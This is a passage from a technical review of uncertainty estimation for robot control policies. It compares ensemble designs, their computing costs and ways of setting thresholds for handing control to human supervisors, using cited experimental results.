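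Kirsch suggests that a large network may itself resemble an ensemble, because its output combines the contributions of many internal parts. If so, five very large networks would behave like five large ensembles and agree too much. In a test with handwritten digits, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks, with a different network width for each ensemble. Wider networks disagreed less on both digits and unfamiliar images, though their accuracy was about the same.

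A gate can work just as well with lower disagreement if engineers lower its threshold. The wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing. But Kirsch also cites an experiment by Fellaji and Pennerath in which the same kind of network, trained on CIFAR-10, became much worse at detecting unfamiliar images as it grew. If engineers keep an old threshold after switching to a larger network, the gate may almost never trigger.

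To recover the lost disagreement, Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one, choosing them to differ as much as possible while still fitting the training data. The ten disagreed almost as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width, but they were worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's own uncertainty was. A similar method gave mixed results with large pretrained image classifiers.

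For robot policies, the 2026 experiments described earlier offer only indirect evidence. In Heo and colleagues' shelf task, the ensemble usually gave no well-timed warning when the push stopped short. That would make sense if all three policies had learned to stop too early, but Heo and colleagues didn't report the policies' individual errors or vary the size of the networks.

### Where shared errors come from

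The training data is the hardest source of shared errors to remove. Different architectures don't help much. When Abe and colleagues combined four architectures with similar accuracy, the ensembles did no better on unfamiliar images than their accuracy on familiar ones predicted. The bootstrap can't supply a situation that no demonstration contains, such as the black ice mentioned earlier. Abe and colleagues also reviewed earlier work on forced diversity and found consistent benefits only for small networks or when additional training data was available. Giving each member demonstrations from different people or places might therefore help, but the members could then disagree just because their demonstrators did.

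Shared sensors cause a different problem, since even members with independent errors receive the same wrong reading. If the reading is unusual, the members may still disagree, as in the collision experiments by Lütjens and colleagues. A speedometer that reads 10% too low is more dangerous because its readings look normal. The remedy is a helper with better information, such as the expert in Singi and colleagues' grid, who could see the whole map, because a remote operator who relies on the same speedometer won't notice the error either.

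Many robot policies start from a pretrained backbone, a network that has learned general visual features from other data. If the backbone represents a glass door and an open doorway in nearly the same way, policies that share it can hardly tell them apart. Giving each policy its own copy to retrain may not help much, because the copies start from identical weights. Fort and colleagues found that networks taken from different stages of one training run, with the learning rate raised again at each stage, were less diverse than networks trained from separate random starts. Sharing layers that learn from scratch can also hurt. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that Q-functions sharing all but their last layer failed in the mazes with most settings, while fully separate networks succeeded.

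The members can also share a bad objective. If the reward doesn't penalize scratching the floor, all the Q-functions may correctly learn that scratching doesn't reduce the return, so their agreement doesn't show that an action is safe. Independent targets can't fix this, because every member still learns from the same rewards. One possible fix is a separate model with a different objective, such as the Blocker of Xu and colleagues, which learned from human labels of dangerous states.

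## Measurements of computing cost and cheaper ensembles

A robot that needs 20 commands a second has 50 milliseconds (ms) to compute each one. A policy network that takes 20 ms fits within that limit, but five such networks running one after another take 100 ms, so every command would be late. If the five networks instead share most of their layers (the trunk), which take 16 ms, and each adds a small output layer (a head), which takes 1 ms, the whole ensemble takes 21 ms. But sharing this many layers may also make the members disagree less.

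### Training, memory and delay

Five separate networks also take five times as much computation to train and five times as much memory on the robot. Five processors can run the members in parallel in about 20 ms, but this doesn't reduce the training computation or memory. A single graphics card can also run small networks partly in parallel. When Ghasemipour and colleagues trained 64 separate Q-functions on one card, each training step took only about nine times as long as with one Q-function.

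The robot also doesn't have to wait for the whole ensemble before it moves. In the example, one member could choose the command in 20 ms, and the other four could run in the remaining 30 ms of each step. Those four need 80 ms in total, so they would complete a check every three steps. An alarm would then come about 140 ms after the observation that caused it. In that time, a car at 20 m/s travels almost 3 meters. This delay matters for automatic braking, but hardly at all when a person needs several seconds to take over.

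Many newer policies plan a sequence of actions, called a chunk, in one go. A robot that executes ten actions per chunk at 20 commands a second needs a new plan only every 500 ms, so even the slow ensemble has time to finish. But if nothing checks the robot in between, a cup that slips right after one check goes unnoticed for half a second.

### What the cheap designs share

The simplest cheap design is one trunk with several heads, like the Atari agent described earlier. *BatchEnsemble* (2020) shares weights in every layer instead. Each layer has one common weight matrix $W$, and member $k$ adds two vectors of its own, $r_k$ and $s_k$. Its weights are

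$$W_k = W \circ (r_k s_k^\top),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights, and each member adds only 512 numbers. Ten members therefore need about 71,000 numbers per layer instead of 655,000. This saves memory but much less computation, because the computer still has to process a copy of the input for every member.

MIMO (multi-input multi-output) uses one network with several inputs and outputs. During training, each input receives a different observation and each output is trained to match its own input, so the network has to develop partly separate paths. After training, every input receives the same observation, and the outputs are treated as those of separate ensemble members.

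*Packed-Ensembles for Efficient Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) divides a network into narrower ones that share no trained weights and run in a single pass. A member half as wide as the original network has about a quarter of its weights, so four such members together need about as much computation as the original. However, each member is less capable than the full network.

With dropout, each random choice of active units acts as a different ensemble member. *Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) replaces the random choices with a fixed set of masks. If the masks don't overlap, each one selects a separate small network. With a large number of masks, the method behaves much like dropout.

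Dropout needs only one trained network but has to run it many times. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (Brach, Sick and Dürr, 2020) replaces the repeated runs with a calculation. If a unit outputs 2 and dropout switches it off half the time, its output has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1. The method carries such means and variances from layer to layer and gets the final spread in one pass. On nine prediction datasets, it closely matched the accuracy of 10,000 random passes and cut the running time from 2–31 seconds to 0.04 or 0.05 seconds. This is 50 to about 600 times faster, although the paper claims a speedup of roughly 10,000 times. The networks tested had only one hidden layer. The shortcut can't improve dropout's signal, and dropout was a poor substitute for separate models in several of the experiments above.

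### Cheap Q-ensembles on control tasks

Ghasemipour and colleagues tested three ensemble designs that need less computation against an ensemble of separate Q-functions in offline reinforcement learning. The table shows training speed as a fraction of the speed with a single Q-function.

| Design | 4 members | 64 members |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 64% | 11% |
| BatchEnsemble | 72% | 29% |
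| MIMO | 90% | 61% |
| Several heads | 92% | 88% |

On simulated walking and running, the compute-saving designs were competitive with leading methods, and BatchEnsemble did best among them. In the harder mazes, BatchEnsemble and MIMO failed with most settings, as did several heads on one trunk, with either 4 members or 64. The designs that saved the most time were therefore of little use on the task that most needed good uncertainty estimates. Each compute-saving design had only two runs per setting, compared with five for separate networks, but chance is unlikely to explain failures across so many settings.

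Nguyen, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning*, report a better result for shared weights. Their Q-ensemble, which uses the same kind of layer as BatchEnsemble, had an average score of 83.6 over 15 datasets, compared with 74.4 for PBRL, an earlier method with separate Q-functions. A training epoch took 18 seconds instead of 103, and memory use fell from 1.8 to 0.97 gigabytes.

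Shared weights don't explain all of this. PBRL does extra work on actions missing from the data, and the new method updates its policy only every second step. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test their method with separate networks, and their tasks were all walking and running, where designs that need little computation had already done well. The ensemble members also learn from a shared minimum, the kind of target that failed in the mazes. On one dataset, the score was 113 with ten members but 23 with 15 and close to zero with 2 or 20. The number of members sets how cautious the method is, so engineers can't choose it only to suit their computer.

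### A small network that imitates a large ensemble

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Epistemic Neural Networks*, leave the main network alone and add a small one, called an epinet. The combined output is

$$f(x,z) = \mu(x) + \sigma(\phi(x), z),$$

where $\mu$ is the main network, $\phi(x)$ are features from inside it, $\sigma$ is the epinet and $z$ is a random vector. Each value of $z$ acts as a different member. The main network runs once per input, and only the small epinet has to run again for each new $z$. Part of the epinet is a fixed random network, which has the same role as the prior functions described earlier. Training the epinet doesn't change the main network, so engineers can add one to a network that is already trained.

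Osband and colleagues used joint predictions to test whether the variation with $z$ reflects ignorance. Suppose a network predicts that a random person is equally likely to call a drawing a rabbit or a duck. If people really are divided, two people will both say "rabbit" 25% of the time. If everyone agrees but the network hasn't learned which animal it is, the chance that both say "rabbit" is 50%. An ordinary network can't distinguish these cases, but an epinet can, because its answer changes with $z$ only in the second case.

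On ImageNet, a network with an epinet made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of them. Adding the epinet hardly changed the network's ordinary accuracy. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (2022) averages the predictions for 1,000 values of $z$, which would be impractical with 1,000 full networks. But an epinet that reads only the main network's features can't respond to differences that those features have lost, a weakness it shares with policies that have a shared backbone.

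### Large models that control robots

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large pretrained network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. Many VLAs use flow matching, which starts with random noise and moves it toward an action chunk in small steps. At each step the network predicts a velocity, which is the direction and speed of the next move.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) measures disagreement between separately trained flow-based policies. It follows one policy's path from noise to action and compares the velocities that this policy and another predict along the path. This should avoid many false alarms when several different actions would work, because the policies don't each choose one at random before the comparison. But it requires at least two complete vision-language-action models (VLAs).

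The alternative that requires the least computation reruns only the part of the VLA that generates actions. In *Look Where It Matters* (2026), the part that processes images and language runs once, and the action part then produces several chunks from different noise. If their planned hand movements are close together, the robot executes the average chunk. Otherwise, the system processes part of the image again in more detail. The spread of these chunks, like the gap between RESETTLE's two proposals, mainly shows how varied the learned actions are.

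### Perturbing one model

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, create members by adding small random changes to the weights of a trained VLA. The change to a weight matrix with $d$ inputs is

$$\Delta W = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{d}}\,AB^\top,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are narrow random matrices and $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. Storing $A$ and $B$ takes far less memory than storing a new copy of $W$. The method then works as follows:

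1. Create four changed copies, which stay the same for the whole run.
2. Give the original and the copies the same observation and the same starting noise.
3. Compute the variance of their planned actions and average it over the last five plans.
4. Raise an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set on 50 successful runs.

The robot executes only the original model's actions. Because all five models start from the same noise, any disagreement comes from the changed weights.

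Lee and Har tested this on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that changes the positions, surroundings or appearance of objects in simulated household tasks. They did 6,000 runs with a VLA called π0.5 and compared three baselines. ACE varied only the noise and measured how widely the hand positions spread across the samples. PCA-KMeans and RND measured how unfamiliar the model's internal features were. AUROC is the chance that a random failed run scores higher than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

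| Score | Simulation, AUROC | Simulation, balanced accuracy | Physical arm, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA-KMeans | 0.625 | 0.568 | 0.822 |
| RND | 0.736 | 0.630 | 0.948 |
| ACE | 0.843 | 0.706 | 0.716 |
| Varying the noise | 0.814 | 0.712 | 0.803 |
| Changing the weights | 0.866 | 0.760 | 0.862 |

Changing the weights gave a higher AUROC than varying the noise in all 12 groups of simulated tasks. In one failed run, the robot picked up a bowl and put it where the plate had stood in training, although the plate had moved. The disagreement crossed the threshold before the failure, so the copies didn't all repeat the memorized movement with equal confidence. But varying the noise gave earlier alarms on average, about 49% of the way through a run, compared with 56% for changing the weights.

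For the physical arm, the training data showed a green cup and the test used a black one. RND did best in this test, perhaps because unfamiliar features are a better sign of failure when the arm does a single task in one place. The test had only 50 runs, 20 of which failed.

The method needs no further training, but $\sigma$ has to be tuned. The best value was 0.6 in simulation and 0.1 on the arm, where 0.3 gave an AUROC of 0.40, worse than guessing. Lee and Har chose the value for the arm using ten recorded failures, which other users might not have. They also didn't compare the copies with separately trained VLAs, so we don't know how much of a real ensemble's signal the copies preserve.

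They give no running times either. Five models require up to five passes per plan, but in simulation a single changed copy reached an AUROC of 0.852, compared with 0.866 for four. Using one copy instead of four would cut the extra passes from four to one, with a small loss in AUROC.

### Measuring familiarity after training

Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, dropped disagreement and asked how well the training demonstrations cover the current situation. They store the VLA's internal features for observations from the demonstrations and compare the features of each new observation with them. The score is

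$$u(z) = 1 - k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z),$$

where $z$ are the new features, $Z$ the stored ones, $k$ a similarity between 0 and 1, $K$ the table of similarities among the stored features, and $\lambda$ a small constant. With one stored observation and $\lambda = 0.001$, the score is 0.001 for an identical observation, 0.75 for one with a similarity of 0.5, and 1 for one with no similarity. This is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process, so it falls as relevant demonstrations are added.

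One version reads features from the vision-language part of SmolVLA, a small VLA, and the other reads them from the action part. The tests compared both versions with seven other scores, including velocity disagreement between two policies, on LIBERO-10, a set of ten simulated household tasks. In the table, the correlation shows how well low uncertainty matched success across tasks. The AUROC shows how well each score distinguished altered starting observations, such as a blacked-out camera or a reworded instruction, from normal ones.

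| Score | Correlation with success | Altered observations, AUROC | Time for 500 situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity disagreement, two policies | 0.75 | 0.80 | 38.8 min |
| Familiarity, vision-language part | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.8 min |
| Familiarity, action part | 0.75 | 0.86 | 8.9 min |

The times are for whole computing jobs, so they don't measure the delay in a control loop. The faster version also saved time in training. Over 15 rounds of collecting demonstrations and retraining, it took about 15 minutes of extra computing, compared with 15 hours for the ensemble.

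Counting each task's demonstrations gave a correlation of 0.82, which makes the other correlations less impressive. Keller and colleagues therefore also tested handoffs to a stronger policy within each task, on a scale where 0 is random timing and 1 is timing with perfect hindsight. With normal starting positions, no score did better than 0.11. With altered observations, which the stronger policy had trained on, the action-part version scored 0.46 and velocity disagreement 0.40. When the target object was partly hidden, the stronger policy succeeded 9 percentage points less often than the original, so a handoff would have lowered the success rate.

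Separate scores for each input can also help a helper identify what is wrong. When the robot's reported hand position was off by 3 centimeters, the vision-language version did no better than chance at detecting the error (AUROC 0.50), but a score based only on the robot's own position data detected it every time. None of these scores can detect when a policy fails in a familiar situation, like the robot in the narrow doorway.

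*VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines a similar distance in the features with a comparison of overlapping action chunks, which may help there. If a policy plans ten actions, executes five and plans again, the start of the new plan should roughly match the five actions left over. Both signals come from the VLA's normal operation, so the extra computation is minimal.

### One network with 128 driving plans

Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025), in *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, use "ensemble" to mean many plans from a single network. Their simulated car processes its camera and laser data once, then turns 128 samples of random noise into 128 possible paths. This took about 34 ms on a fast graphics card, practically the same as for one path and only slightly longer than the 30 ms of the system their method builds on. Increasing the number of denoising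 steps from two to 16 raised the time to 66 ms.

The car normally follows one of the paths but brakes if the variance of their planned speeds exceeds 0.4. Wintel and colleagues tested this rule on LAV, which uses unfamiliar towns, and Longest6, which has denser traffic.

| Benchmark | Driving score without rule | With rule | Vehicle collisions per km without rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
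| LAV | 76.4 | 78.1 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Longest6 | 62.6 | 61.9 | 1.10 | 1.02 |

The changes in driving score are smaller than the four-to-six-point spread between runs. Driving slightly slower everywhere raised the LAV score by a similar amount, though more routes ran out of time. The paper reports that the variance exceeded 0.4 in fewer than 0.001% of about 700,000 frames on Longest6. That would be fewer than seven frames, too few to explain a clear change in driving, so the figure may be a misprint.

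Of the 100 most uncertain moments on Longest6, 83 involved other road users. Wintel and colleagues attribute part of this to the unpredictability of traffic and acknowledge that the variance can't distinguish that unpredictability from gaps in what the model has learned. High variance is therefore a better reason to brake, as at the intersection with a blocked view, than to call a remote operator.

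### Which savings keep the signal

The safest savings keep the ensemble members separate. Running members on parallel processors, checking disagreement less often and using narrower members preserve independently learned weights, but the first requires more hardware, the second reduces warning time and the third lowers accuracy. Sharing trained layers is riskier because the members can no longer disagree about anything those layers get wrong, and the maze results show that good scores on easier tasks don't rule out failure on harder ones. If only the noise varies, the members all have the same learned weights.

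Changing the weights of one model restores some of those differences, but all the copies stay close to a single solution, so they may differ too little, like Fort and colleagues' snapshots from one training run. Familiarity scores don't measure disagreement, yet they matched the ensemble in Keller and colleagues' tests, though that ensemble had only two members. A team with a small policy can probably run five separate members and has little reason to accept these risks. With a large VLA, a familiarity score and one changed copy would add little computation, and they could cover different failures, since the score responds to unfamiliar inputs and the copy to unstable actions.

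## Experiments on setting the threshold within a budget of human help

A robot that acts 20 times a second takes 72,000 steps an hour. A gate that flags 1% of them flags 720, or one every five seconds on average. Nobody could respond to each flag separately, but flags tend to come in runs because a robot in trouble usually stays in trouble for a while. If the gate merges neighboring flags into interventions of 20 steps each, the person intervenes 36 times an hour. The amount of help therefore depends on both the threshold and the rule for ending an intervention.

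### What an interruption costs

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *LazyDAgger*, measured the burden on the person in units of one robot step. In the form they later used for ThriftyDAgger, the burden is

$$B = C \times (L + I),$$

where $C$ is the number of handoffs, $L$ is the delay for switching to the person and back, and $I$ is the average number of steps for which the person then has control.

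Suppose switching takes five seconds in all, or 100 steps. If the person responds to 720 flags separately, for one step each, the burden is $720 \times 101 = 72{,}720$ steps, slightly more than the hour itself. If the person controls the robot for the same 720 steps in 36 interventions of 20 steps each, the burden is $36 \times 120 = 4{,}320$ steps, or 3.6 minutes.

The formula counts only the person's time, not the damage from handing off too late. Hoque and colleagues also assume the robot can pause while it waits for the person, which is reasonable for an arm folding cloth but not for a car in traffic.

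### Learning the threshold from human takeovers

EnsembleDAgger came without a method for choosing its doubt threshold. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) sets the threshold using data from human takeovers. Whenever the supervising driver takes over, the system records the policy ensemble's doubt, defined as $\sqrt{v_1^2 + v_2^2}$, where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the members' steering and speed commands. The threshold is the average of only the last quarter of these records, because by then the policy resembles the final one.

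Kelly and colleagues tested the threshold in simulation on a task that required weaving between stationary cars on a two-lane road. They started the trained policy in states with doubt below the threshold, which they call the permitted set, and in states with doubt above it. The policy had 0.6 collisions per kilometer when it started in the permitted set and 7.5 when it started outside it, where it also left the road 20 times as often.

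Both groups of starting states came from the same range of speeds, angles and distances to obstacles, so the second group did not consist only of hopeless cases. But the range extended 6 meters to either side of the median, and the two lanes together are only 6 meters wide, so some starts were probably off the road. These easy cases may explain part of the difference.

Kelly and colleagues also mapped the doubt of a policy trained on a real car and compared the map with the positions of obstacles and road edges. In one layout, tripling the learned threshold marked dangerous areas as safe, and dividing it by three marked safe areas as dangerous. Over 40 random layouts, the learned threshold was close to the best value on every measure they used. Since the scale of disagreement can vary far more than threefold between ensembles, a threshold copied from another system is unlikely to work.

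In a small trial with the real car and simulated obstacles, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. A policy trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and one trained only on demonstrations had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the data is too limited for firm conclusions. They compared ways of training a policy and left ways of triggering a handoff for future work.

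A gate with this threshold would probably request help too late. The records come from moments when an attentive driver took control, but someone who is busy elsewhere needs a warning several seconds earlier. The threshold is also an average, so in perhaps half of the recorded takeovers the doubt was below it and the gate would not have requested help. Setting the threshold at a low percentile of the records would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms.

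### A stricter condition for returning control

A score that hovers around the threshold can make control switch repeatedly between robot and person. Suppose a gate hands control to the person when the score exceeds 1.0, and the score over eight steps is 0.8, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.7 and 0.4. If the robot regains control as soon as the score drops below 1.0, the person takes over three times, for one step each. If the score must first drop below 0.5, the person takes over once, for six steps. With a switching delay of 100 steps per takeover, the burden is 303 steps in the first case and 106 in the second, even though the person drives for twice as many steps in the second.

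LazyDAgger adds such a gap, known as hysteresis, to SafeDAgger. Its trigger is SafeDAgger's learned prediction of how far the robot's action will differ from the teacher's, rather than ensemble disagreement, but the same return rule would work with any score. LazyDAgger also uses the real difference between their actions, which is available while the teacher is in control, to determine when to return control, whereas SafeDAgger still relies on its prediction.

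In three simulated running tasks with a program as the teacher, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger, and its policies performed at least as well. It often needed more help per handoff, so whether it saves the teacher time depends on the delay at each switch. Its total burden on the teacher was lower than SafeDAgger's at any delay in the first task, but only at delays above 4.3 and 7.6 steps per switch in the other two. At 20 steps a second, even 7.6 steps take less than half a second, and a person who has to break off other work needs longer than that to take over.

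Hoque and colleagues then had a physical arm smooth, align and fold a piece of cloth, with a person available to help. The arm succeeded in eight of ten trials with LazyDAgger's rule and in two of ten with SafeDAgger's. LazyDAgger switched control less often (21 times, compared with 53) but used more human actions (43, compared with 34). The limits for taking and returning control were equal in this experiment, so hysteresis can't explain the improvement. It probably came from using the real difference between the person's actions and the robot's, since SafeDAgger often ended its interventions before the person got past the difficult part.

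Hoque and colleagues had to rerun the experiments with different values to choose the two limits. With a human teacher, this tuning would itself require a lot of the teacher's help.

### ThriftyDAgger's rule

ThriftyDAgger replaces the tuning with one number, the intervention budget $\alpha$, which is the share of timesteps at which the robot may request help. It combines two scores, novelty and risk. Novelty is the variance of the policy ensemble, which has five members here. Risk is $1 - Q(s,a)$, where $Q$ estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task after taking action $a$ in state $s$, discounted slightly for delay.

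If $\pi(s)$ is the robot's proposed action, the robot hands off control when

$$\text{Novelty}(s) > \delta_h \quad\text{or}\quad \text{Risk}(s,\pi(s)) > \beta_h .$$

While the person is in control, their action $a_h$ is available for comparison. The robot takes over again when

$$\lVert \pi(s) - a_h \rVert^2 < \delta_r \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Risk}(s,\pi(s)) < \beta_r .$$

All four limits come from recorded data, and the system updates them during training:

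- $\delta_h$ and $\beta_h$ are each the $1-\alpha$ quantile of their score over the states the robot has visited. With a budget of 1% and 5,000 recorded states, the 50 highest novelty scores lie above $\delta_h$ and the 50 highest risk scores above $\beta_h$.
- $\delta_r$ is the average squared difference between the robot's and the person's actions in the states where the person had control.
- $\beta_r$ is the median risk, so the robot can resume only in a state that is safer than half of those it has visited.

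The risk condition triggers a handoff in familiar but difficult places, like the narrow doorway. Hoque and colleagues trust the risk estimate only near states it was trained on, so the novelty condition triggers a handoff in unfamiliar states regardless of the estimated risk.

### Threading a ring over a peg

Hoque and colleagues tested the rule in simulation. A robot arm had to pick up a ring and thread it over a cylinder, and a person could take over with a keyboard. Every method started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps, and ThriftyDAgger had a budget of 1%. They also tested ThriftyDAgger without the novelty condition and, separately, without the risk condition. Removing the risk condition leaves ensemble disagreement as the only trigger. The human step counts below are the published totals minus the 2,687 steps in the demonstrations.

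| Method | Handoffs in training | Human steps in training | Success alone afterwards | Success with help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24/100 | 17/20 |
| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48/100 | 11/20 |
| HG-DAgger (a person decides) | 124 | 1,705 | 57/100 | 20/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 60 | 2,555 | 49/100 | 12/20 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 87 | 936 | 49/100 | 18/20 |
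| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73/100 | 20/20 |

The full rule produced the best policy but also collected the most help. The person controlled the robot for 42% of the training steps despite a 1% budget, because the budget limits how often handoffs start, not how long they last. An average handoff lasted 49 steps with the full rule and 11 without the risk condition. The requirement to get below the median risk probably accounts for most of this difference. Some of the gain from 49 to 73 successes may come from more than four times as much human data rather than from better timing. The amount of data can't be the whole explanation, because a policy trained only on demonstrations succeeded 24 times out of 100 with about 4,000 steps of data.

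Under the burden formula, ThriftyDAgger placed a higher burden on the person than LazyDAgger at any switching delay. Its burden was lower than SafeDAgger's if the delay exceeded about ten steps, and lower than HG-DAgger's only if the delay exceeded about 61 steps, though the formula leaves out the constant watching that HG-DAgger requires.

The last column is more relevant to handoffs after training. Human help raised the robot's success rate from 49% to 90% when disagreement was the only trigger, but only to 60% when risk was the only trigger. Twenty runs are few, but the gap is large and suggests that ensemble disagreement found most of the moments when this robot needed a person. Hoque and colleagues also tried ThriftyDAgger on a physical robot that routed a cable, and with ten people who each supervised three simulated robots.

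### How two triggers overrun one budget

ThriftyDAgger sets its novelty and risk thresholds so that each uses the full budget, which means the two together can exceed it. With a budget of 1%, each flags 1% of steps, and together they flag between 1% and 2%. The total is 1% if they always flag the same steps, 2% if they never do, and $1 - 0.99^2 = 1.99\%$ if they are independent. ThriftyDAgger should come close to 2%, because its risk score is meant to catch states that are not novel.

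In the ring task, Hoque and colleagues measured switch rates of 1.15% for novelty and 0.79% for risk, and described both as approximately within the budget. Together they could add up to 1.94%. The training totals were also higher when the triggers were combined. The robot handed off in 0.96% of the steps it controlled with novelty alone, 0.81% with risk alone, and 1.4% with both.

A simple remedy is to give each trigger half the budget. Engineers could also raise both thresholds together until only 1% of past steps cross either one, which avoids wasting budget where the triggers overlap. Neither remedy makes the rate exact, because the thresholds come from past states and the robot's policy keeps changing. The remedies also don't limit how long a handoff lasts, so a team with one hour of help per day would need to budget for $C \times (L+I)$, not just $C$.

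### When the budget doesn't match the need

A quantile threshold sets roughly how often the robot asks for help, regardless of how much help it needs. Like the percentile rules for action advice, it keeps triggering requests after the robot has mastered the task. It also allows only a few requests when the robot fails everywhere.

In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) compared these gates by giving each the same 2,000 steps of help from a simulated expert driver, who succeeded in 84% of test drives. The EnsembleDAgger policy succeeded in 60% of test drives, with the expert in control for 55% of the training steps. The ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 58%, with the expert in control for 21% of the training steps. A policy that only copied 2,000 steps of demonstrations succeeded in 33%.

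Cai and colleagues' own method, AIM, reached a success rate of 82% with the expert in control for 24% of the steps. AIM learns a score that is high where the robot's action differs from the expert's, and spreads this score back to the states that lead there, as a Q-function does with rewards. Without this backward spread, success dropped to 57%, about the same as with the other two gates. AIM also uses a quantile threshold, set at the top 5% of its scores, so its advantage comes mainly from a score that predicts later errors rather than from a better way of setting the threshold. In one example, the car in front swerved and the ensemble's variance gave no warning. In another, ThriftyDAgger kept requesting help along an entire row of traffic cones, including stretches of straight road it had often driven.

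*ASkDAgger* (Luijkx, Ajanovic and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose the error rate instead of the number of requests. When the robot is uncertain, it shows the teacher its planned action, and the teacher approves it or demonstrates a better one. These responses show how uncertain the robot was when it was right and when it was wrong, so the system can adjust the threshold to catch, say, 90% of the bad plans, or to keep the overall success rate above a minimum.

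If the teacher saw only plans above the threshold, the system would get no feedback on bad plans below it. The robot therefore also asks at random, with a small probability. Random queries could also expose a mistake shared by all members of an ensemble. Because the teacher has to judge each plan, the method suits decisions such as where to grasp an object, but not control that requires 20 motor commands a second.

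A novelty score that needs no ensemble of policies can also reduce interruptions. In *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (2024), such a score led to significantly fewer switches than EnsembleDAgger in every environment tested.

### Sharing ten people among a hundred robots

With a fleet, the number of people on duty sets the budget. If 30 robots cross the threshold and ten people are free, lowering the threshold brings no more help, and it matters more which robots get help first. Hoque and colleagues studied this problem in Fleet-DAgger. Every robot receives a priority score at each timestep, and each free person goes to the waiting robot with the highest score. Robots with a score of zero get no help even if someone is free. Once assigned, a person stays for a minimum time, which prevents the rapid switching between robot and human control that LazyDAgger's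 return rule also addresses.

The experiments used 100 simulated robots and ten programmed supervisors. One version sent supervisors first to the robots with the highest ensemble variance, then to fallen robots. The researchers' own version, C.U.R. (constraint, uncertainty, risk), normally puts fallen robots first, then uncertain ones, then those at risk of falling. Early in training, it leaves fallen robots waiting because correcting the others yields more useful data.

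C.U.R. achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of the other methods. After training, Hoque and colleagues let each policy run for another 10,000 steps with no help except resets, and counted the tasks the fleet completed:

| Task | Random priority | Ensemble variance | C.U.R. | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 746 | 618 | 771 | 894 |
| Four-legged walking | 207 | 257 | 257 | 293 |
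| Turning a cube in a robot hand | 7,360 | 3,032 | 6,033 | 21,609 |

Random priority produced a better policy than ensemble variance in two of the three tasks, and it also beat C.U.R. in the robot hand task. The comparison with ensemble variance is not quite fair, because Hoque and colleagues matched the expected amount of human help between random priority and C.U.R., but not for ensemble variance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a policy learns most from help given to the most uncertain robot, since the ensemble members may disagree most about a robot that is already beyond rescue.

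In the walking tasks, adding supervisors helped less and less. Fleets with 25 and 50 supervisors did about equally well, and ten gave the highest return on effort. With only one supervisor, robots fell faster than the supervisor could set them upright, which left no time for teaching. A minimum help time of five steps worked better than a minimum of one step or of 20 or more. The simulation let supervisors move between robots with no delay ($L = 0$). With a realistic delay, the best minimum would probably be longer.

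Hoque and colleagues also ran a trial with four physical arms, each pushing a cube, and two remote people. C.U.R. did best there too, but by a small margin. They suggest that uncertainty was less useful with real people, who may choose any of several equally good pushes.

A fleet can also alert a person to watch a robot before anyone takes control. In *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (2024), learned anomaly detectors alert a person, who monitors the robot and decides whether to step in. A false alarm takes some of the person's attention but does not interrupt the robot.

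### Conformal prediction with recorded runs

None of the thresholds so far comes with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning any score into a calibrated decision, can provide one. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) applies it to successful runs of a policy:

1. Record $n$ successful runs and note the highest score in each.
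2. Sort these maximums from lowest to highest.
3. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\delta$, use the maximum at position $(n+1)(1-\delta)$, rounded up, as the threshold.

With 50 runs and a limit of 10%, the position is $51 \times 0.9 = 45.9$, so the threshold is the 46th lowest maximum. A new successful run then has at most a 10% chance of crossing the threshold at any point. The guarantee covers the entire run because the method uses each run's highest score. A limit of 1% per step is much weaker, since it could allow interruptions in most runs of 200 steps. With fewer than nine runs, the position exceeds the number of runs, and no finite threshold can guarantee the 10% limit.

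*Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* sets its thresholds in nearly the same way, at the 90th percentile of the maximums. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) uses a conformal threshold to decide when a fallback controller should take over from a policy that is likely to spill a bottle.

The guarantee requires that the calibration runs and the new run be exchangeable, meaning that their order does not affect their joint probability. Independent runs in the same kitchen satisfy this, but moving the robot to another kitchen or retraining its policy can break it. Calibrating on successful runs also does not determine how many failures the gate detects, and even a score made of random numbers would satisfy the same guarantee. Calibrating on failing runs could limit the share of missed failures, but someone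 would first have to collect enough failures.

### Adjusting when the expert changes strategy

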